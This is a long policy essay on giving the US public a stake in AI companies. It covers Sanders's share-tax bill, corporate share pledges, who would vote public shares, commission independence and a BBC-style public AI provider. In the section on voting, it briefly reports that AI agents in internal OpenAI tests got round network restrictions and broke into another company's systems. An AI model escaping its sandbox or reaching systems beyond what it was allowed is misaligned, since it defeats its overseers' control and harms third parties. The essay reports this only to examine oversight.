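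The Constitution requires any "direct" tax to be divided among the states in proportion to their population. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes, but a tax on owning property is still direct. If a court put the share tax in that category, the bill could not work. Mississippi has a little under 1 per cent of the population, so companies there would have to supply about $60 billion of a $7 trillion fund, and the state has no AI industry near that size.

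Sanders's drafters accordingly called their levy an excise, meaning a tax on an activity, which need only be uniform across the country. Their precedent is *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on doing business as a corporation, measured by the corporation's income. But the amount of Sanders's tax does not depend on how much AI business a company does. A company with $201 million of AI sales and one with $80 billion would both owe half their shares, which makes it look like a tax on ownership. The Court's latest relevant ruling, *Moore v. United States* (2024), upheld a one-off tax on Americans who held shares in certain foreign companies, but the majority stressed that it was not ruling on taxes on wealth.

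The other constitutional problem is the Fifth Amendment's requirement that the government compensate owners for property it takes. Courts do not normally treat even a heavy tax as a taking. Opponents would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay for raisins it took from growers. A federal price-support programme had required the growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent of it in one year. The bill's defenders could answer that the raisin programme was not a tax, and that a company gives up nothing when it creates new shares. The second argument is weak, because issuing the new shares would halve the value of the existing ones.

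Ilya Somin, a law professor who disputes the public's moral claim on AI, calls the plan unconstitutional in the title of his article. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose law article underlies the bill, defend a tax paid in shares. The opponents have the stronger argument on direct taxes, because the fixed half is hard to explain as a charge on activity. The takings question is closer, but if the government lost, the Treasury would owe shareholders roughly what it had received, turning the tax into a $7 trillion purchase.

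Congress could greatly reduce the risk by levying an excise on AI sales, set as a sum of money, and letting companies pay in shares if they preferred. At a rate of 10 per cent, Anthropic would have owed about $8 billion on its revenue in late 2026, equal to half of 1 per cent of its shares. At that pace, the fund would need about a decade to reach 5 per cent, and a company could choose to pay cash instead.

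### Gifts of shares

A company that gives up shares voluntarily has no reason to sue. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes OpenAI's idea that each leading AI company would give a 5 per cent stake to US sovereign funds. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that talks on this idea were at an early stage in July 2026, although OpenAI had first approached the White House more than a year before.

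Five per cent of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, enough to pay each resident only about $6 a year. Sanders estimates that a 50 per cent stake in the taxed companies is worth $7 trillion, which implies that together they are worth $14 trillion. If each gave 5 per cent, the fund would have $700 billion and could pay everyone about $100 a year, a tenth of what Sanders advertises.

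A company giving shares to the fund would probably create new ones, which would dilute its existing owners. At OpenAI, those owners include a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. If the Foundation still held the 26 per cent it received in the restructuring, the gift would reduce its stake to 24.7 per cent, a loss of about $11 billion. Some of the fund's wealth would therefore come from assets that OpenAI had already dedicated to the public.

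The government would also need a fund to hold the donated shares. Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven points out that none exists and that an executive order cannot create one. Deutscher adds that the OpenAI scheme may need an act of Congress.

A company that donates shares may also want something from a government that buys from it and regulates it. The day before news of the talks broke, the Commerce Department lifted export controls it had imposed on one of Anthropic's models. Nobody has reported a link between that decision and the talks over shares, but one such decision could easily be worth more to a company than 5 per cent of its stock.

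A law allowing the fund to accept gifts could require the government to publish, each year, every contract, licence and enforcement decision involving a donor. The first sign of trouble would be a donor that kept winning decisions its competitors lost. A gift with conditions about future regulation would be worse, and Congress should refuse it.

### Shares for public money

Intel gave the US government shares in exchange for funding. The chipmaker had won large federal grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to bring chip factories back to the United States, but by August 2025 it had received only part of the money. The Trump administration agreed to release the rest in return for shares. The government put in $8.9 billion, of which $5.7 billion was unpaid grants and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips. The government received 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each,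 about a sixth below the market price that day, and a warrant to buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories.

Taxpayers gained from the deal, because the government had already agreed to give Intel the money and now received shares for it, which rose fivefold in value by the following June. Much of that gain was due to timing, because Intel was in serious trouble when the government bought the shares and recovered afterwards. Intel gave up a subsidy it would not have had to repay, and the deal diluted its existing shareholders' stakes. The company accepted because it needed the cash.

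The method has spread, and American Action Forum counts direct federal stakes in more than a dozen companies. In spring 2026 the government took shares in nine quantum computer developers, including IBM. The method would be harder to use with AI laboratories, because private investors have offered them far more money than any federal grant programme has. If the Treasury had put $20 billion into OpenAI's data centres in exchange for new shares at the $852 billion valuation, it would have received 2.3 per cent of the company. The government has the most leverage in such an exchange when a company is short of money, but that is also when a public stake looks most like a bailout. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from spending any money on rescuing an AI company.

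Governments can often do better by asking for shares at the start. A government that expects to subsidise power lines, land or loans for data centres could write the share price, or a formula for it, into the programme before anyone applies. Intel's shareholders had reason to complain because the terms changed after the company had won its grants.

### Shares at full price

A government that has no subsidies to exchange for shares can still buy them. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company, so the government would need only Congress's consent, because Congress must provide the money. The drawback is that bought shares return much less than donated ones. Five per cent of Anthropic at the offer price would have cost $75 billion. If the Treasury borrowed that at 4 per cent, it would pay $3 billion a year in interest. An annual payout of 5 per cent of the shares' value would bring in $3.75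 billion, leaving $750 million, or about $2 per resident. If the shares were a gift, the payout would be about $11 per resident.

Buying shares is worthwhile if they rise quickly, as GIC's stake in Anthropic did when it tripled in value. But GIC invests Singapore's accumulated reserves and can wait out a bad decade. A heavily indebted government that borrows to buy shares is speculating, and it has to pay the interest whether or not AI prospers.

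### Anthropic's own fund

Anthropic announced a different arrangement on 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed its prospectus. If stockholders approved, it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, report that the fund would be a wholly owned limited liability company. At the offer price, the committed shares would be worth about $75 billion, more than the government would have received from OpenAI.

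Anthropic owns the fund, although the fund's name suggests that it is public. Because Anthropic holds the shares through its own subsidiary, the public receives nothing until the fund gives the shares away or sells them and spends the proceeds. According to an AP report carried by Boston 25 News, a limited liability company doesn't have to meet the minimum yearly payout required of private foundations, and it has to disclose less. It can also do things a charity cannot, such as pay individuals directly. Anthropic mentioned helping workers harmed by AI, and ruled out lobbying and political donations.

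Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only when the shares move to a public charity. This offers some reassurance, because the company gains little from just announcing the fund. But Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told AP that the announcement was more an intention to act later than an act.

The fund could receive another 2 per cent of the shares for every 50 per cent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, but the increases are at the board's discretion, and Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the plan. The value needed for each increase also depends on how the company measures the rises. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and each rise were 50 per cent of that baseline, the fund would reach 15 per cent after five increases, when the company was worth $5.25 trillion. If each rise were 50 per cent of the value at the previous step,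 the company would have to be worth $11.4 trillion for the fund to reach 15 per cent.

Anthropic says that about 20 per cent of its shares will go to public purposes once other pledges are counted. That is four times what OpenAI suggested giving the government, but it gives the public no rights. No citizen can claim a payment, no legislature can change the fund's priorities, and a future board could decline every increase. Anyone judging the fund can check whether its governing documents set a fixed yearly minimum and whether the company can dismiss its trustees. If there is no minimum, the clearest warning sign will be several years in which the shares stay where they are.

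### What the public already owns

Millions of Americans have a public stake in AI through the pension funds of state and local governments. *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026) reports an estimate by the Equable Institute, a pension research group, that these funds hold between $578.1 billion and $706.6 billion in AI-related companies. That is 9 to 11 per cent of their assets, and at least thirteen times the value of a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI. Few of the funds set out to own so much of one industry. Equable's *The Many Ways AI Will Reshape Pensions* attributes most of these holdings to the growing weight of AI companies in the stock market.

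The holdings are public in a limited sense. Teachers, police officers and other public employees are entitled to fixed pensions, which do not grow when Nvidia's share price rises. But if a fund falls short, the state or city has to put in more by raising taxes or cutting services, so the general public already carries much of the risk.

Sanders's tax would fall on these funds too. Nvidia is their largest AI holding, at $47.3 billion. If Nvidia doubled its share count by issuing new shares to the federal fund, the pension funds would lose about $23.7 billion, and taxpayers would have to replace some of it. A national fund would still spread the money more widely, since it would pay people who have no public pension. But part of the estimated $7 trillion would come from other public funds. Congress could compensate pension funds with units in the federal fund, but that would leave a smaller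 fund for everyone else.

A public fund's shares can also lose value quickly. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 per cent between 6 October 2026, when they closed at $239.24, and 20 November, when they closed at $125.53. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during that period. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, held some 46 million of the shares in June, and a stake of that size fell from about $11 billion to $5.8 billion between the two dates. The shares jumped 31 per cent when the board reinstated Huang, but ended November about 36 per cent below their October peak.

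The average public pension fund could absorb Nvidia's fall, because Nvidia makes up only about 2.5 per cent of its assets and the fall cost it about 1.2 per cent. A fund that owned only AI shares would have no other assets to limit its losses. If the shares of every company in Sanders's fund fell as far as Nvidia's did, the fund would shrink from $7 trillion to about $3.7 trillion and the yearly payment would drop from $1,030 to $540. The cut would probably come at a bad time, since a collapse in AI shares would also reduce tax revenue and jobs.

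Averaging the fund's value over time makes payments fall less after a crash. The bill averages over one fiscal year and Alaska over five. With a five-year average, a crash in the fifth year would reduce the payment only to about $930. The fund would then be paying out 8.6 per cent of its remaining value, and if prices did not recover, it would have to sell more and more shares to keep paying. Its managers could reduce this risk by gradually exchanging AI shares for other investments, as Alaska did with its oil money, but the fund would lose votes in the companies with each sale.

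## Deciding who votes the public's shares

Somebody has to vote the shares that a public fund keeps, and who does so can matter more than the size of the stake. A fund that owns a tenth of a company but has no votes has less influence than a government that holds one golden share and has no money invested.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, and to answer for it if they don't. Shareholders usually fail to detect problems. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its importance only after an audit in July, and an annual shareholders' meeting would not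 have helped.

| Who votes | What they could stop | What they could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | Any decision |
| Fund managers under published rules | Pay deals and the election of directors, if enough other shareholders agree | Anything the board decides without a shareholder vote |
| Directors chosen by the fund | Any decision that reaches the board, if they have a majority | Decisions that managers take alone |
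| The holder of a golden share | The decisions on its list | Anything missing from the list |
| An independent commission | Whatever its shares and directors allow | A president who replaces its members |

### No votes, or votes by rule

The simplest choice is to give up the votes. Non-voting shares can earn the same dividends as voting shares, and no politician can use them to pressure a company. The US government instead took ordinary shares in Intel and promised, with limited exceptions, to vote them as Intel's board recommends. This is worse for the other shareholders than a non-voting stake, because with 9.9 per cent of the votes pledged to the board, anyone who wants to defeat it needs about 55.5 per cent of the rest.

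Norway's $2.2 trillion fund votes under published rules and supports the company by default. A branch of the central bank manages the fund, so ministers stay out of individual votes. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting records*, the fund posts its voting instructions five days before a meeting where it can, and gives a reason whenever it opposes a board.

The fund does use its votes. In November 2026 it announced that it would oppose Elon Musk's $1 trillion pay deal at Tesla's meeting on 3 December (The News International, 2026, *Norway’s wealth fund set to vote against Musk’s Tesla pay package again*). Tesla's shareholders had approved the deal by about three to one a year earlier, over the fund's objection, and the 2026 vote was mainly advisory. The fund intervened more usefully when it supported investors who wanted Google's parent company to explain how it monitors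 governments' use of its cloud and AI services (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*).

Critics complain that the fund seldom goes further. TRT World's *Norway's $1.8T wealth fund falls short on climate ambitions* reported that the fund had voted against 17 of the 21 climate resolutions a Norwegian campaign group examined in 2024. Boursorama's *Le fonds souverain norvégien pas à la hauteur de ses ambitions climatiques* reported that the group's 2025 review found the fund disagreeing with management in only three of 23 votes at oil and gas producers. Campaigners chose the resolutions, so the counts partly measure whether the fund agrees with them. The fund says it considers whether a proposal addresses a material issue, how prescriptive it is and how broad its scope is.

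A review by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK is harder to dismiss, because it compared the votes of Norway's oil fund with the fund's own stated expectations. It covered nearly 29,000 proposals at 850 technology companies since 2013. *Oljefondets manglende handling i Big Tech-aksjer*, an opinion article about the review on Head Topics, says the fund repeatedly voted against proposals that seemed to match those expectations, including requests for information about the ethics and risks of AI. The fund replied that a minority shareholder should not micromanage and does better by talking to companies privately. That is reasonable for an owner of about 1 per cent, but not for an owner of half the votes, whose abstention would decide the result.

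Norway's voting rules may also be a poor fit for an American fund that owns shares in AI companies. Norges Bank Investment Management explained one vote by writing that voting rights should be proportionate to a shareholder's claim on the company's cash, and that any exception should be temporary. An American fund with that rule would have to oppose the Class T share, which lets Anthropic's trust elect most of the board. The rule is meant to protect ordinary investors, but the fund would be using the public's votes to oppose the company's main safety check.

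### Board seats and golden shares

A director sees far more of a company than a shareholder does, and can read the test results for an unreleased model, question the people who ran the tests and vote to dismiss the chief executive. But a single director on a board of seven is easy to outvote, and normally owes loyalty to the company even if a public fund put them on the board.

Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would elect as many directors as its shares allowed. Those directors would have to advance the bill's five goals, such as worker welfare and public safety, even at the expense of the company and its other owners. Nobody could sue them for doing so, and American Action Forum points out that private directors who voted with them would be immune too. If the board kept an unprofitable data centre open to save jobs, investors would lose their usual right to sue.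 Directors do need some protection to put safety ahead of profit, but a clause covering only safety decisions would have provided it.

A golden share requires neither a large holding nor a seat on the board. The best-known American example dates from June 2025, when the Trump administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel on condition that the government received one. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production abroad, cut the promised investment or, for some years, close plants. Donald Trump decides whether to consent while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments decide after that.

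A golden share can change a company's decision quickly. U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, in the autumn of 2025, but dropped the plan within weeks once the administration objected. The government had justified the share on national security grounds but used it to protect jobs. Listing the decisions that the holder can veto doesn't limit the reasons for a veto. A better charter would also state the permitted reasons and let the company challenge a veto in court.

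For an AI company, the decisions that need the golden shareholder's consent might include a sale to a foreign buyer, the transfer of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and the release of a model that had failed specified tests. The last item is the hardest to draft. OpenAI's agents broke out during internal tests, so a veto over public releases would not have applied. The list would have to cover internal use as well, and the government would need its own testers to know when to object. With a golden share, the government can make a company do something new, such as test a model for longer, only by refusing consent until it does.

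### What half of Anthropic would give the public

Bernie Sanders's Senate office promises that the bill's commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. Ordinary shares in Anthropic would give it little power to do so. All the Class A shares together carry 49.9 per cent of the general vote, and the founders' single Class F share carries the rest. A fund with half the Class A shares would cast 24.95 per cent of the vote, and would lose to the founders even if every other ordinary shareholder joined it. The fund would also have no say in choosing the four directors whom the trust elects. Anthropic warns its investors, as Protos reported, that they cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

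One possible exception is ending the trust, which takes the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders. If only Class A shares count towards that majority, a fund with exactly half of them could block the move by refusing to support it.

But the bill requires the fund to get half of every class of share, whatever the company's charter provides, so Anthropic would have to issue it a second Class F share and a second Class T share. Two Class F shares can't both cast 50.1 per cent of the vote. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* also notes the prospectus's assurance that the special votes will not be diluted, so someone would have to rewrite the charter. The natural solution is for the two holders to split the class's votes, at 25.05 per cent each.

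| What the fund holds | Its share of the general vote | What it could do to the board |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of Class A | 2.5 per cent | Nothing |
| Half of Class A | 24.95 per cent | Nothing |
| All of Class A | 49.9 per cent | Nothing if the founders object |
| Half of Class A and one of two Class F shares | 50 per cent | Fill the three seats outside the trust's control with the help of any ally |
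| The same, plus one of two Class T shares | 50 per cent | Also veto any change to the trust's four directors |

The Class F share would double the fund's vote from a quarter to exactly half, and the founders would lose their majority. Since some shareholders never vote, the fund would usually win.

The second Class T share would do more harm. If the trust and the fund backed different directors, the class vote would tie one to one. In Delaware, a director generally stays in office until shareholders elect a successor, so the sitting directors would remain, and neither holder could remove them alone. If one of the four directors voted to release a model against the trustees' advice and the trustees wanted to replace that director, the commission, which must consider financial solvency as well as safety, could refuse. The trust would then have lost its only real power over the company. A Delaware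 court might eventually appoint a custodian to break the tie.

According to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic planned for the possibility that the Class T share would pass to someone else. Its directors would then still have to follow the rules on its public-benefit purpose, but this requirement would not resolve a tied vote.

Companies would also have 90 days to prepare before the tax took effect. The bill taxes stock but not contracts, and since 2024 Delaware has let companies give stockholders considerable power over board decisions by contract. Anthropic might therefore move some of the founders' power out of the Class F share before the fund could claim half of it. The drafters could prevent this by taxing any right to control the board, whatever its legal form. They could also exempt shares that carry no income and belong to an independent trust. The fund would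 then take half the founders' special vote but none of the trust's shares.

### The seven commissioners

Under the bill, seven commissioners would cast all these votes. The president would nominate them from names supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them.

| Seat | Who supplies the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
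| Labour representative | Senate majority leader |
| Manager of large public funds | Speaker of the House |
| AI expert | Senate majority leader |
| Privacy expert | Speaker of the House |
| Public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

The president would have 30 days to nominate someone from each list. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. The bill's official summary describes the names as bipartisan, but the text requires only that the leaders consult senior committee members of both parties on five of the seats. The minority leaders would submit no names. A majority leader could comply with the party limit by listing independents who agree with the majority.

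The lists have no minimum length either. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, Democratic leaders would write every list and could put a single name on each. Trump, or any president, would then have a good constitutional complaint. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not appoint officials who carry out federal law, and a one-name list comes close to that. Requiring at least five names for each seat would reduce the problem.

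The bill gives all seven commissioners five-year terms and does not stagger them. The leaders of one Congress could therefore choose the whole commission, and the leaders of another could replace nearly all of it five years later. The arrangement at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would suit a fund better. Its governors serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years.

The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than those at Anthropic's trust. Nobody could become a commissioner within two years of working for a taxed AI company, or take a job at one within five years of leaving the commission. Commissioners would also have to sell any AI shares. But they would be paid by the day, which suggests part-time work, even though they would be responsible for votes at dozens of companies. They would publish their votes only quarterly, whereas in Norway citizens can object before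 the meeting.

One clause would undercut the safety case for the fund by barring the commission from using its votes at two competing companies in any way that had the effect of coordinating their competitive conduct. The concern behind the clause is real. American Action Forum notes that federal antitrust law already stops one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, and doubts that anyone could enforce the clause when all the fund's directors pursue the same goals. But competitive conduct includes the timing of releases, so if the commission thought that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should all hold back a dangerous class of model for six months, it could hardly vote for the delay at all three. It could slow one company while customers moved to the others. Congress could fix this by allowing joint action based on a published safety finding, with a time limit and court review.

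### Independence from the president

The bill would let a president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used the same words in 1914 to protect the members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Eleven days after Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC's protection was unconstitutional.

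The case began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters for how that power is used and so must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not address removal, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

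The ruling might not apply to a public fund. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it sided with the Federal Reserve by five votes to four. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the majority placed the Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power. The Reserve's defenders trace it to the First and Second Banks of the United States, in which the federal government held a fifth of the shares alongside private investors.

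A designer should assume that a president could dismiss all seven members of the commission on the first day, although Sanders's drafters could argue that it resembles those banks. Like any investor, it would own and vote shares, and it would not write regulations, judge cases or sue anyone. But it would sit inside the Treasury, hold shares that companies had surrendered as tax, and have orders from Congress to change how those companies behave. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's view that an agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", and the commission's work closely fits that description.

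The Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority. If five of the seven commissioners had to approve any vote, and no party could hold more than four seats, the president's party would need at least one commissioner from outside it. The president could dismiss the other three, but the remaining four could not approve any vote until the Senate confirmed a replacement. This protects the public from a captured commission by preventing it from voting, so the law must also specify how the shares are voted in the meantime. The fund could split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, which would make it neutral. Congress could also require an automatic vote against a few changes, such as ending Anthropic's trust.

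Three other designs would put more distance between the votes and the White House, at some cost.

| Who holds the votes | Why the president could not easily interfere | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve | The Court has protected its governors | New duties could weaken the historical argument that protects them |
| State funds | Presidents cannot dismiss state officials | Half a company split among 50 states leaves each with 1 per cent |
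| A private purpose trust | The trustees choose their own successors | Voters cannot remove them either |

The dissenters in *Slaughter* raised the problem with the first design when they asked how far the Reserve could depart from its predecessors and still keep its exemption. The private trust would have to be private in fact. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak was part of the government for free-speech purposes, regardless of what its statute called it, because the government had created it and appointed most of its directors.

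State funds look the most promising. They already exist, and many have professional managers. Alone, each would be as weak as Norway's fund, but they could publish their votes early and vote together on the important ones. A president who wanted to control them would have to persuade dozens of governors and boards.

### Owning companies and regulating them

Nathan Sanders and Schneier, who prefer taxes and public AI models to a public shareholding, object that a government with a share of the profits has a reason to regulate less. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues more broadly, in remarks reported by Leddy, that Washington cannot be neutral when it buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies that it partly owns. The American Action Forum adds that the companies could use the government's seat on the board to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors.

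The objection that owning shares would corrupt regulators is strong if the government holds half the company, but much weaker if its stake is small. If federal corporation tax takes 21 cents of each dollar of profit, shareholders own the remaining 79 cents. A 5 per cent stake would raise the government's share of that dollar from 21 cents to about 25, and a 50 per cent stake would raise it to about 60. Anyone who thinks that a small gift of shares would corrupt regulators has to explain why the existing tax has not already done so.

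David Sacks worries more about the fusion of company and state than about lax regulation. People ask AI models about politics, so whoever controls an AI company can influence what millions of them read. After *Slaughter*, a president could replace the commissioners, who could elect new directors, who could tell the staff to change how a model discusses the president. The courts forbid officials to coerce private companies into suppressing speech, but an owner giving orders to its own company may not count as coercion. A law could bar the fund from voting on what a model says or instructing its directors about it, and let users sue if it did.

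Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, reply that private ownership concentrates power as well. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the present arrangement is neutral. But it doesn't show that the public's say should come through shares, because a statute could impose duties on the companies without giving the government a financial stake in their growth.

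Norway has tried to be both owner and regulator of its oil industry for more than fifty years. In 1972 it created a state oil company, Statoil, now Equinor, and a separate directorate to supervise the industry, while a ministry set policy. By the 1980s politicians feared that Statoil had become too powerful, and in 1985 they moved much of its share of the oilfields into direct state ownership. Two years later, huge cost overruns at its Mongstad refinery forced out its chief executive and board. Although the state owned the whole company, it had learned of the overruns late. The state now owns 67 per cent of Equinor and keeps ministers and civil servants off the board. Since 2004 Norway has also had a safety regulator separate from the body that promotes good use of the oil.

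The separation has worked reasonably well for safety, though Norway's auditor general criticised the regulator in 2019 for making too little use of its strongest sanctions. Norway has been less successful at restraining the pace of the industry. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, parliament gave the companies temporary tax relief, and many new projects followed. Norway takes 78 per cent of oil profits in tax, so it would have had a reason to keep drilling even without Equinor. Its experience suggests that a state can regulate how its own company operates but will find it much harder to slow down an industry whose revenue it relies on.

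In 2011, Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller compared ten oil-producing countries and found that separating the owner from the regulator had worked where institutions were capable and politics was competitive. The United States meets both conditions, but its separation would be weaker than Norway's. The bill gives the shares to a commission and the job of breaking up companies to the FTC, and after *Slaughter* the same president could dismiss the leaders of both.

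### Signs that the votes are serving the wrong purpose

The clearest warning sign is the government relaxing a rule before a payout. The bill bases each year's payment on the fund's average value at the twelve month-ends of the federal fiscal year, which starts in October. Suppose Washington dropped a testing requirement and AI shares rose by a tenth, adding $700 billion to a $7 trillion fund. This would raise the year's payment by about $100 a person if it happened at the start of October, but by less than $9 if it happened the following September. A rule dropped early in the fiscal year of a presidential election therefore deserves particular attention.

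Officials may also begin to cite the fund when they argue against a rule. It is fair to publish an estimate of what a safety law would cost households in lost payments, but a regulator who uses that estimate as a reason not to act is thinking like a shareholder. Congress could forbid regulators from considering the fund's value and require them to publish any contact with the commission.

If the fund publishes its votes with reasons, they are evidence of whether it votes independently. A fund that sides with management almost every time, including against proposals that match its own stated goals, has given up its influence over the company. A commission may be under political pressure if it votes against a company shortly after the company's chief executive has criticised the president, or if its members lose their jobs in the weeks before a contested vote. Seats that stay empty for months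 are an earlier sign, because a president who can't get a loyal commissioner confirmed may be content to leave the seat vacant.

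## Building a public AI provider, with public broadcasting as the precedent

A government can also set up its own AI provider and leave the existing companies alone. It then has no shares to vote and no owners to compensate, and people choose whether to use the public service. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who object to state shareholdings, prefer this route. But the public has to cover the provider's running costs, and the provider has little influence unless people use it.

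Broadcasting has a long record of public bodies working alongside private competitors. The BBC began in 1922 as Britain's only broadcaster and had a generation to build an audience before commercial television arrived in 1955. American public broadcasting took its modern form in 1967, when three commercial networks already had most of the viewers. A public AI provider would be in a similar position to the American broadcasters, because private companies already have most of the users.

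### The case for a public option

Schneier's short essay *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (March 2024) compares a public provider to roads and the postal service. He argues that the provider would guarantee everyone access to the technology, and that private companies would have to match or beat its price, quality and ethical standards to win customers.

When there isn't enough computing power to serve everybody, a company can raise its prices or look after its largest customers first. A public agency could publish a rule, for example that clinics come before advertisers, and would have to defend it. Schneier lists rationing among the decisions the public would gain a say in, along with the use of copyrighted work in training and the terms for police and medical use.

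A public model would affect private companies largely by limiting what they can charge. Suppose a customer values a private assistant at $30 a month and a free public one at $12. The customer will pay the company at most $18, because above that the public model is the better deal. If the private model's value rises to $50 while the public one's stays the same, the limit rises to $38. The public model doesn't have to be the best to hold prices down, but its effect weakens as it falls further behind.

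The BBC has raised standards in its industry, though more as a buyer than as a competitor. From 2017 it required the programmes it commissioned to measure their carbon emissions with a calculator called Albert, and from 2022 it required new ones to earn Albert's certificate. ITV, Netflix and Sky are now adopting the certificate for their British programmes, according to *Britain's Story* (2025), the UK government's consultation paper on the BBC's future. The BBC accounts for 23 per cent of all investment in original British programmes, so producers had a strong reason to comply. A public AI provider might gain similar influence by supplying schools and hospitals.

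The Public AI Network, a group of researchers and technologists to which Schneier contributes, also calls in its *Public AI White Paper* (2024) for funding that keeps public models and data available to the people who have built on them. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper partly by members of the network, that free downloads alone don't achieve this, because somebody must still pay for the chips to run a downloaded model, adapt it to a task and keep the service going.

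Many people already use commercial AI for free, so a public service would need to add something. Tan and colleagues answer that companies can withdraw what they offer. Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026, and press reports said Meta was moving from downloadable models to closed ones. But people who lost free access to Qwen Code could switch to a competitor the same day. The case for public provision is stronger where companies have little reason to serve people well, as with languages that have few speakers, or where records are too sensitive to send abroad.

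### How Britain built the BBC

A royal charter, which the monarch grants on ministers' advice, sets out the BBC's mission and how it is governed, regulated and funded. The current charter took effect in January 2017 and expires on 31 December 2027, when the BBC would cease to exist unless a new charter replaced it.

The licence fee provides 65 per cent of the BBC's income, or £3.84 billion in the latest year, according to informitv's *Plans for future funding of the BBC* (2026). A household that watches live television on any channel, or anything on the BBC's iPlayer service, must pay £180 a year. Because households pay the fee directly, a minister who dislikes a news report can't cut the money in the next budget.

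The minister sets the licence fee for several years at a time. In an amendment to its agreement with the BBC, the UK government (2022) recorded a six-year settlement that froze the fee for the first two years. Within months, inflation had passed 10 per cent. Over a decade, the BBC's income from the fee has fallen by more than 30 per cent in real terms. A long settlement protects a broadcaster from sudden punishment, but it also keeps the fee in place if it proves too low.

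The BBC's board has fourteen members (UK government, *Dr Samir Shah CBE is confirmed as the new BBC Chair*, 2024). Ministers choose the chair and the four members for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the king formally appoints them. The board appoints the other nine, including the director-general, who runs the BBC. Ministers therefore choose only five of the fourteen members, but half of the ten non-executives who oversee the management. The charter limits terms to four years, with one reappointment, according to a Privy Council (2025) order reappointing the member for Scotland.

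The chair is the weakest point in the BBC's independence from government. Richard Sharp resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had broken the appointment rules. He had not disclosed that he tried to introduce a senior official to a man offering financial help to Boris Johnson, the prime minister who appointed him. The Media Reform Coalition (2026), a campaign group, wants to end all government appointments. It cites a BBC survey in which only 43 per cent of 872,000 respondents thought the corporation was effective at being independent of government. The respondents were self-selected, so they don't represent the whole country, but they were account holders who use the BBC.

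The BBC also has an outside regulator, Ofcom, whose *Operating Framework for the BBC* (2024) covers performance, content standards and the BBC's effect on competition. In April 2025 Ofcom blocked a planned extension of the music station Radio 2 because it could have seriously harmed commercial radio.

Copying that last power for AI would cause trouble, because supporters of a public provider want it to take customers from private companies that charge too much or treat people badly, and a regulator with Ofcom's duties might forbid that. A charter could rule out treating lower prices and better terms as harm to competition, while still letting the regulator stop exclusive deals over public data.

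### The charter review of 2026

By December 2026 the BBC had a year left on its charter and no agreed way to fund itself. The number of households with a licence had fallen by 2.4 million from its 2017 peak, to 23.3 million. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told LBC that 94 per cent of the country uses something from the BBC while only 80 per cent pays (*‘No decisions made’ on extending licence fee to secure BBC's financial future*). The culture minister Fiona Twycross warned that, if present trends continue, the BBC could lose the equivalent of its entire news and radio divisions over the next parliament (Meakin-Durrant, *BBC on course to lose ‘equivalent of entire news and radio divisions’*).

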